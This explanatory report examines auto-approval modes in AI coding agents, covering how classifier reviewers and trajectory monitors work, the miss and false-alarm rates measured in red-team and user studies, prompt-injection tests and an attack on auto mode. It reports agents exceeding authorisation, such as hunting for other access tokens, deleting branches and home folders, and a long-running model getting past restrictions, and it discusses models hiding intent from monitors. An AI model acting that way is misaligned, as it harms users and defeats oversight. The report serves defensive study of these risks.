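Full bypass is called Full Access in Codex and Run Everything in Cursor. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's version only for isolated containers and virtual machines, and even there a user's own rules can forbid an action or require a prompt. GitHub Copilot has two versions, which GitHub (2026) announced in the spring. Under Bypass Approvals, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, Copilot approves all tool calls but still stops when it has a question for the user. Under Autopilot, it approves its own actions and works until the task is complete, although command-line users can limit how many times it continues by itself. These names may change, since Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now describes a session-wide level named "Allow all".

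Review by a model usually supplements the other kinds. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* first runs any call on the user's list, then sandboxes what it can, and sends the rest to a model that can allow the call, suggest another approach or ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, in which a second Codex agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. Its policy is to allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, refuse critical ones, and allow those in between only if the user has given enough authorisation. In the snapshot, this reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way forward four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

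### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode, Claude Code's form of model review, in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans a week later, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

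According to Anthropic, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode since version 2.1.283, on every plan and through every cloud provider, when they run in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for unattended runs launched by a script.

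### What auto mode is meant to stop

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one internal case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
- Honest mistakes: the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may treat a resource as its own test copy when other people are using it.
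- Injected instructions: someone has planted text in a file or web page that redirects the agent to the attacker's purpose. This is known as prompt injection.
- Misalignment: the model pursues a goal of its own. In March, Anthropic said that it didn't see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had examples of both from testing its models internally. The classifier, the model that reviews the agent's calls, doesn't need to work out why the agent made them. If an agent is about to send passwords to an unknown server, the classifier should block it whether the agent is careless or hijacked.

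This works only if the action itself looks dangerous. Anthropic notes that if a model's actions look harmless but its reasoning reveals bad intent, catching it requires a different monitor that reads the reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn against relying on Codex's reviewer to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the model could make an innocent-looking request or act within the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't review actions.

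### Which actions the classifier reviews

Claude Code sorts each action into one of three tiers, and the classifier reviews only the last.

The first tier contains read-only actions, such as searching files, and anything that the user's own rules already allow. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one test command, stay in force, but users can suspend those too so that the classifier reviews nearly every shell command.

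The second tier contains edits to files in the project folder. These run without review because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Claude Code makes an exception for some sensitive files, including its own settings.

The classifier reviews everything else: most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project. When the agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, the classifier reviews the delegation before the subagent starts. This early check is needed because the subagent's instructions come from the first agent. A reviewer that saw only those instructions would mistake them for the user's, and everything the subagent did would appear authorised.

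In the hotel project, the edit that sets the time zone to UTC falls in the second tier, so neither a person nor a model reviews it. But the later command to run "fix_dates.py" reaches the classifier, even if the developer had previously allowed all Python programs.

### A fast check and a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to block the call if in doubt. Calls it allows run immediately. If it flags a call, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

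Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Over 500 harmless calls, that would mean about 42 false alarms with the fast check alone and 2 with both stages. The second stage also lets through a few dangerous calls that the first had caught. Careful reasoning on every call would be slow and expensive, so the second stage runs only on the small share that the fast check flags.

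When the check produces no answer, for instance because a request times out, Claude Code and Codex both hold the action back.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions for Claude, and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's messages to the user and all tool results.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the classifier might accept that without checking.

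The classifier doesn't receive tool results because they are the main route for injected instructions. Suppose a web page contains instructions for the agent to send the project's passwords to some address. The classifier doesn't receive the page, but it does receive the agent's attempt to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

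Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it could read the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the classifier misses facts that appear only in tool results. In the hotel project, it could read "fix_dates.py", because the agent wrote it through a tool call, but it couldn't read the settings file that points to the live database. Claude Code now supplies a few such facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

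Codex's reviewer does see tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, it can also look things up but rarely does. Such a reviewer is more likely to discover the live database, but it also has to read text that an attacker may have written.

### How it reads the user's authorisation

The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also has lists of actions to block and exceptions to allow, and Anthropic ranks them in four levels:

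1. Some rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending private data to outsiders.
2. Other rules block destructive actions, such as changes to a live system, but exceptions or the user's instructions can override them.
3. Exceptions permit particular actions that a rule at the second level would block.
4. Where no exception applies, a message from the user that directly and specifically describes the action also permits it.

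An explicit instruction such as "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite history that other people rely on, but a request to "clean up the repo" (the project's stored code) doesn't. The approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new one.

Users can also restrict the agent in ordinary language. If a developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes she has finished her review. This lets her add a checkpoint in the middle of a run, but the checkpoint is less dependable on a long run because Claude Code condenses older parts of the conversation and may drop her message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule that forbids the action.

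Wang, Li and Tian doubt that any model can do this job without human participation, because users' requests are imprecise and leave out some of what the model needs to know. They also note that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument is much weaker now, because auto mode was already in preview and became a default four months later. Their point about imprecise requests is stronger. Auto mode doesn't treat a vague request as permission for destructive acts, which is sensible for a mass deletion but doesn't help with the choice of UTC.

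### "Clean up old branches"

The deleted-branches case in Anthropic's incident log shows how the parts work together. The user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" without saying whether this meant branches on the user's own machine or on the team's shared server.

The agent first listed the branches on the server. In auto mode, that step would run without review because it changes nothing. The agent then wrote a pattern to match the branches it considered old and issued a command to delete them. That command would go to the classifier because no narrow rule allows it and it isn't an edit to a project file.

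The fast check, which leans towards blocking, would probably flag a mass deletion. The slower check would then compare the command with the user's four-word request, without access to the list of branches or the agent's reasons for thinking them old. The classifier would block the deletion because it is destructive and hard to reverse, and the user never mentioned the server.

The agent could then show the user the branches it had selected and ask which to delete. A reply naming two branches and saying to delete them from the server would be specific enough to clear the block. The user would have decided what to delete from the server, but only because the agent responded to the block with a question. It could instead have deleted the branches on the user's machine and reported that it had finished.

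### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the run normally continues. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action later. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

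If every alarm halted the run, false alarms would make long runs impractical. Suppose the classifier reviews 500 harmless calls during a run, and each has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996^500, or about 86%, so most runs of this length would stop needlessly. Instead, a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row over 500 calls would be about 1 in 31,000. But they often share a cause. If nobody has identified a storage service as the company's, the classifier may block every upload there, and Anthropic says repeated refusals for one destination usually mean such information is missing. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the classifier is missing information about the company. A person can help in both cases, so the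 rule has a fair chance of pausing the agent at a real intervention point.

The 20-block limit applies to the whole session. If 0.4% of harmless calls are wrongly blocked, a session with no harmful calls reaches the limit after about 5,000 reviews on average, so a very long session may be interrupted for human review just because of its length. OpenAI's Codex avoids this by counting only recent denials. It ends the turn after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

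In March, a Claude Code run with no user interface, and so nobody to answer, ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this, and Claude Code now refuses the action and continues the run. One misunderstanding no longer ends an overnight run, but an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions also keeps running.

### When a person is called in

With auto-approve modes, agents stop for a person much less often. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own account of satisfied customers, and longer stretches of work don't show that the missing interruptions were unnecessary.

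At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, a 400-action run would produce about 29 approval requests under manual approval. With Auto-review, it would produce 0.12 stops, or about one stop in every eight runs. If each run contains two moments that need a person, as in the earlier example with 1 action in 200, nearly all of those moments will pass without a pause.

Auto mode also makes the timing of prompts less predictable. With manual approval, the developer knows that the agent will stop before it runs a command. In auto mode, the first prompt may come after five minutes or not at all, depending on what the agent attempts and how the classifier classifies it. The classifier checks for danger, but the developer may be needed to clarify what she meant.

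Claude could fill that gap by asking questions, but auto mode encourages it to keep working instead. It still asks when the user's instructions explicitly call for it, so the developer could tell it to ask about anything the code doesn't settle. She would still be relying on Claude to notice when something is unsettled.

Some users restore human checks for particular actions. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and another at Gusto who checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A rule that requires a permission prompt also works in auto mode, but it can stall a run overnight.

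Claude Code can avoid the stall for one type of action. When an agent in a terminal session tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the prompt shows a two-minute countdown. If the user presses a key, Claude Code waits for her decision. If nobody responds, it refuses the deletion, tells the agent what to do instead and lets the rest of the work continue.

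## Whether auto-approval makes coding agents safer

In auto mode, a classifier checks most of the hotel agent's commands instead of the developer. Whether this makes the upgrade safer depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have bypassed permissions and let everything run, even a classifier that stops half of the dangerous commands is an improvement. The same is probably true if she would have clicked "allow" on nearly every prompt. But if she would have read each command and worked out what it does, the classifier may let through something she would have stopped. When Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, it described the feature as a substantial improvement on bypassing permissions, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

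### What the classifiers miss

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both matter, because a reviewer could achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking every action.

Anthropic's classifier had a 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls. How often it misses dangerous actions is harder to measure, because agents rarely attempt them. Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or that had come to light afterwards, and the classifier let through 17% of them. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, many of them disguised.

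With only 52 cases, 17% means about nine misses, and the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. This range accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the cases. The 52 cases exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be worse at detecting.

Anthropic accepted some of these misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The fast first check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and 1.8% of the leaks, and adding the slower second check roughly tripled those rates.

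In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. In others, it treated the user's approval of an earlier action as covering a new, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

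Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for software maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, reach or risk of the work was not. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. One reason is that 36.8% of the changes were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. For example, when the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead.

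The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks its decisions didn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately made every request ambiguous. They also ran the test within weeks of auto mode's release, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Still, a developer who gives vague instructions should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

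Some of the improvement came from attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

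Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates but describes some problems that remain for any such classifier. One is when to block. Blocking as soon as the hotel agent writes "fix_dates.py" also stops many drafts that would never have done harm, while waiting until the agent runs the program leaves only one chance to catch the problem. Another problem is how to get informed consent from users without interrupting tasks that last hours or days.

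OpenAI has published similar figures for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from injected instructions to leak data or run hostile code. The second figure drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though they consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review missed about 10% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but these rates don't show which is safer because OpenAI's test actions were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

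### Compared with no review

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared auto mode with no approval at all. They used two sets of tasks:

| | Harm with no approval | Harm with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 682 ordinary requests that could easily lead to harm | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 102 requests to run a tool with hidden harmful code | 71.6% | 62.7% |

Auto mode reduced harm by about a quarter on the first set, but the difference on the second set is small enough to be due to chance. Agents in auto mode safely completed fewer of the ordinary requests (44.0% compared with 57.4%) and more often declined or paused to ask the user.

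The experiment doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and a small OpenAI model as the classifier, and the runs without approval used a different harness. Claude models might have done much better on the first set. A better classifier would not necessarily solve the problem in the second set, because the danger doesn't appear in the command.

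In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate". The project's instructions for that command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had requested that command. The hotel developer could lose bookings in the same way.

Wu and colleagues built an alternative reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows a model what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the change. In the database task, Caper's report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which led the model to block the command. Replacing auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

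In Claude Code, Caper also blocked fewer harmless tasks than auto mode. Each task with hidden harm had a twin with the same command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 2.0% of these twins while auto mode blocked 3.9%. However, Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy. It has to cut off the internet while it tests a command, so it can't show what "fix_dates.py" would do to a live database on another machine.

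Injected instructions are a separate danger. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, against models with and without an automated reviewer. Anthropic reports these success rates:

| | With an automated reviewer | Full bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but very few succeeded with permissions bypassed either. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it comes to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own and auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The Codex results are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because Auto-review cut the success rate by about 70%.

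The attackers had developed their scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. Trying one scenario ten times is much less informative than trying ten different scenarios. With no successes in 72 scenarios, the true share of such scenarios that work could still be as high as about 4%. The comparison between the two companies is also out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, as Anthropic notes.

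Real accidents also suggest that full bypass is dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), said that this happened most often in Full Access mode, with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. The model would mistakenly delete the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary one.

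The 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected cover many more accidents, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub's public issue pages, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and attacks caused damage that nobody could fully repair.

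Users had let actions through automatically in 80 of the reports, or 28%. This doesn't show how risky auto-approval is, because nobody knows how much of all agent work was auto-approved. If a quarter of it was, auto-approved work produced reports at about the same rate as other work. If a tenth was, the rate was about 3.4 times that of other work, and if half was, about 0.4 times. Users also decide which accidents to report, and nobody reports a deletion that a classifier prevented. Auto mode came out only in the last month the collection covers, so the 80 cases mostly involve settings that let everything run, not review by a model.

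### Compared with an average user

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

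The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts allow a full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having an average tester check everything it allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers did even worse on these commands than on the rest, so people and the classifier seem to find some of the same commands hard to judge.

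The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits with approval fatigue, but part of the drop could be because testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach 50.

The testers had less reason to be careful than the hotel developer, because they weren't protecting their own projects and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People did better in other experiments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45% of harmful requests, and Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every action. But harmful requests were far more common in those experiments than in real coding, which probably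 kept people alert.

Real developers may therefore catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier's 89%. If the classifier's false alarm rate was anywhere near the 0.4% that Anthropic measured in March, it reached 89% while blocking few harmless actions.

The choice of commands may have helped the classifier, though. It typically errs by detecting a danger and then treating the user's words as permission for it. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, so that mistake was unlikely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auto mode handles obvious dangers better than inattentive clicking does, but weaker evidence that it does better on actions a vague instruction might seem to cover.

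Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also did worse at every other level Anthropic tested.

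These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes overall. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review work on live infrastructure themselves, and some do, such as the engineer at the payroll company Gusto whom Vorwerck describes. So manual sessions may contain more serious harm partly because they more often involve systems where it is possible. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random or compare sessions with similar tasks and access.

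Anthropic gives examples of harm that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. These blocks were clearly valuable, but the examples don't show how often auto mode misses harmful actions.

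The number of blocks is no better as evidence. About 10% of Gusto's sessions contained at least one, which Vorwerck takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed calls, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### More work, more exposure

A lower miss rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because a developer who no longer has to answer prompts may give the agent more to do. If the agent attempts N dangerous actions and the reviewer misses a share m of them, N × m get through. In Anthropic's experiment, m was 86.4% for the testers doing manual review and 11.0% for auto mode. Auto mode would let through as many dangerous actions as manual review only if the agent attempted about 7.8 times as many (86.4/11.0).

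The evidence on output suggests a much smaller increase. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts rise in proportion, 100 attempts become 125. Auto mode would let through about 14 of those 125, while manual review would let through 86 of the original 100. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions, but that figure measures how often work pauses, not the amount of work.

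Some developers do increase their use by much more. The Nuro engineer whose agent worked overnight told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. Suppose the hotel developer used to supervise one session for eight hours a day and now runs four for sixteen hours. The agents work eight times as long in total, so if dangerous attempts rise in proportion, slightly more get through than before. She also gets roughly eight times as much work done, so the risk per finished upgrade falls to about an eighth. But if one bad command could destroy the booking records, she should also care about the total risk.

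The break-even point also depends heavily on which miss rates apply:

| Person's miss rate | Auto mode misses 11% | Auto mode misses 17% | Auto mode misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% (paid testers) | 7.8 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 55% (Hossain's volunteers, short description) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% (hypothetical careful reviewer) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Each entry is the number of dangerous actions auto mode can face, for each one the person faces, before it lets more through than the person does. The rates come from different sets of actions, so the combinations are only illustrative. But they show that a reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions is safer than auto mode even when both face the same actions, because she would let through 5 in 100 and auto mode about 11. On requests as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' study, auto mode loses most of its advantage even over the paid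 testers.

The calculation treats every missed action as equally harmful, but a mistake in an unattended run can do more damage because nobody finds it until the morning. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that aren't dangerous commands, such as the hotel agent's choice of UTC, which neither of Anthropic's August comparisons would necessarily have counted. A developer who answers prompts has the project in front of her and may notice such a mistake, though none of these studies measured how often that happens.

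### When a person should still review

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he objects that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. That rate may be tolerable for accidents, but it is more worrying when someone is attacking the agent, because an attacker can keep looking for commands that get through. Willison also wants independent confirmation of the results on injected instructions, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from running a malicious outside package that a project's instructions present as a normal step.

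Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Willison later added that the attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed an attacker's instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the 0-in-720 result, but it shows that those tests left out at least one effective kind of attack.

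In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. False alarms usually only force the agent to retry, but here they prolonged the harm. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited internet access and without the user's passwords, and Willison agrees.

Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice is compatible with its experiment, in which people caught little. The testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, while someone about to change a live system can prepare for a single decision.

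The advice helps only if the person catches a larger share of dangerous commands than auto mode, which caught 89% in the experiment. To check "fix_dates.py", the hotel developer would have to open the program, see which database the settings point to and make sure a recent backup exists. If that takes ten minutes, she can do it for the three commands in an upgrade that touch live bookings, but checking all 400 actions would take more than 66 hours.

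## Supervising a whole run rather than single actions

Even if the hotel developer spent those 66 hours and judged each of the 400 actions correctly, she could still end up with a result she would never have approved.

With the upgrade finished, she asks the agent to write release notes for the travel agencies that use the booking system, and to publish the documentation folder on the chain's website. She has told it that the chain's revenue is private. The agent copies July's revenue from an internal report into its draft to show how much business passes through the system. It then moves the draft into the documentation folder, which only she and two colleagues can open, and publishes the folder as she asked.

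Each step looks harmless alone, as with the bookings shared with an outside contractor. The first leaves the figure on her own machine, the second shows it only to colleagues who already know it, and the third follows her instructions. But together they have put the chain's revenue on a public website.

Her approval of the second step made sense only while the folder was private, and after the third step it no longer was. Approving an action means accepting its effect under current circumstances, which later actions can change. A classifier that judges single tool calls can miss the problem for the same reason. Trajectory monitoring is meant to catch such problems by judging the whole sequence of an agent's actions.

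### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI turned to trajectory monitoring after problems with one of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which is general-purpose and built to work alone for very long periods. It had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of it.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment. The new model often kept trying, and in some runs it got past restrictions and did things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. The two problems probably make each other worse, since a model that keeps trying for hours has more time to find a way past a restriction and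 is more likely to forget its instructions.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and made it easier for users to inspect a session. It also added a monitor that checks the run in progress for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The choice of UTC in the hotel upgrade would not have been grounds for a pause, because that edit broke no instruction.

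To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It didn't publish how many environments it used, what share of the actions the safeguards caught, or how many false alarms they raised. The replays weren't exact, because the model could act differently the second time and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly.

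All the environments came from known failures, and OpenAI had used failures of this kind to improve the safeguards, so the test is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. It also can't measure how often the monitor pauses a run for no reason, so a monitor that paused every run would have passed. The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the missed commands would have killed every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, and did no damage only because it timed out.

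OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt people less often. It says this didn't weaken them, but gives no figures from before or after the change. Raising the alarm threshold alone would reduce interruptions but also catch fewer bad runs, so OpenAI's claim depends on the monitor having become better at telling good runs from bad ones. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention.

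### Measuring whether stepping in helped

A monitor may correctly detect that a run is going wrong but intervene at a point where doing so changes nothing. Human labels are a poor way to assess the timing of an intervention, since the three annotators in Modgil's study couldn't agree on a single action where someone should have intervened. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) judge an intervention by what happens next.

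Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A program checks whether the final records are right. The simulation can return to the exact state before any step, so the researchers can replace one action with a supervisor's alternative and let the same agent carry on alone. They do this five times, and then another five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

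success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one run, the retailer owed a customer compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed to send a complete email about it. Several models reviewed the finished run and supplied a better email. With that email, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five when it repeated its own email as a placebo, so the change scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with its original refund, so that change scored −60. Without the placebo, the better email would have been credited with successes that the agent sometimes achieved with its own email.

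Canale and Soulis also tested five AI supervisors during the runs. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far, without knowing how it would end, and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could replace only one action per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs where it stepped in | Gain in success on failing runs | Good runs where it stepped in | Change in success on good runs |
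|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | 0.0 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run but rescued fewer than half of them, so they lost most of the possible benefit through the timing or content of their interventions. Some of these runs may have been impossible to repair with any single action. Canale and Soulis found five failures that none of the 13 models they tested could repair, even when the models could see the finished runs.

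GPT-6.1 Sol's results show how much timing can matter. When it reviewed the failed runs afterwards, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points, about 15 more than its live interventions did. During the runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to correct. An agent made to read an order early still makes the later decision itself, and can make the same mistake.

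The supervisors did almost no harm to good runs, but Canale and Soulis had chosen good runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, so these runs were probably hard to disrupt. The supervisors also replied immediately. If the agent has to wait for the hotel developer to wake up, a needless alarm can lose it a night of working time.

These results come from one simulated business in which small models did the work, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. Only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors were statistically reliable, so the table doesn't dependably rank them. It is better evidence that a supervisor can recognise almost every failing run and still fail to determine what to do about it or when to act.

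### Acting early or knowing more

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses three points in an unsafe run to describe the time available to a monitor: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm. In the release notes example, the risk becomes visible when the agent moves the draft into a folder that it is due to publish. Publishing breaks the rule and is also the last chance to prevent the harm. If the agent instead scheduled publication for midnight, setting the schedule would break the rule, but someone could still cancel it until midnight.

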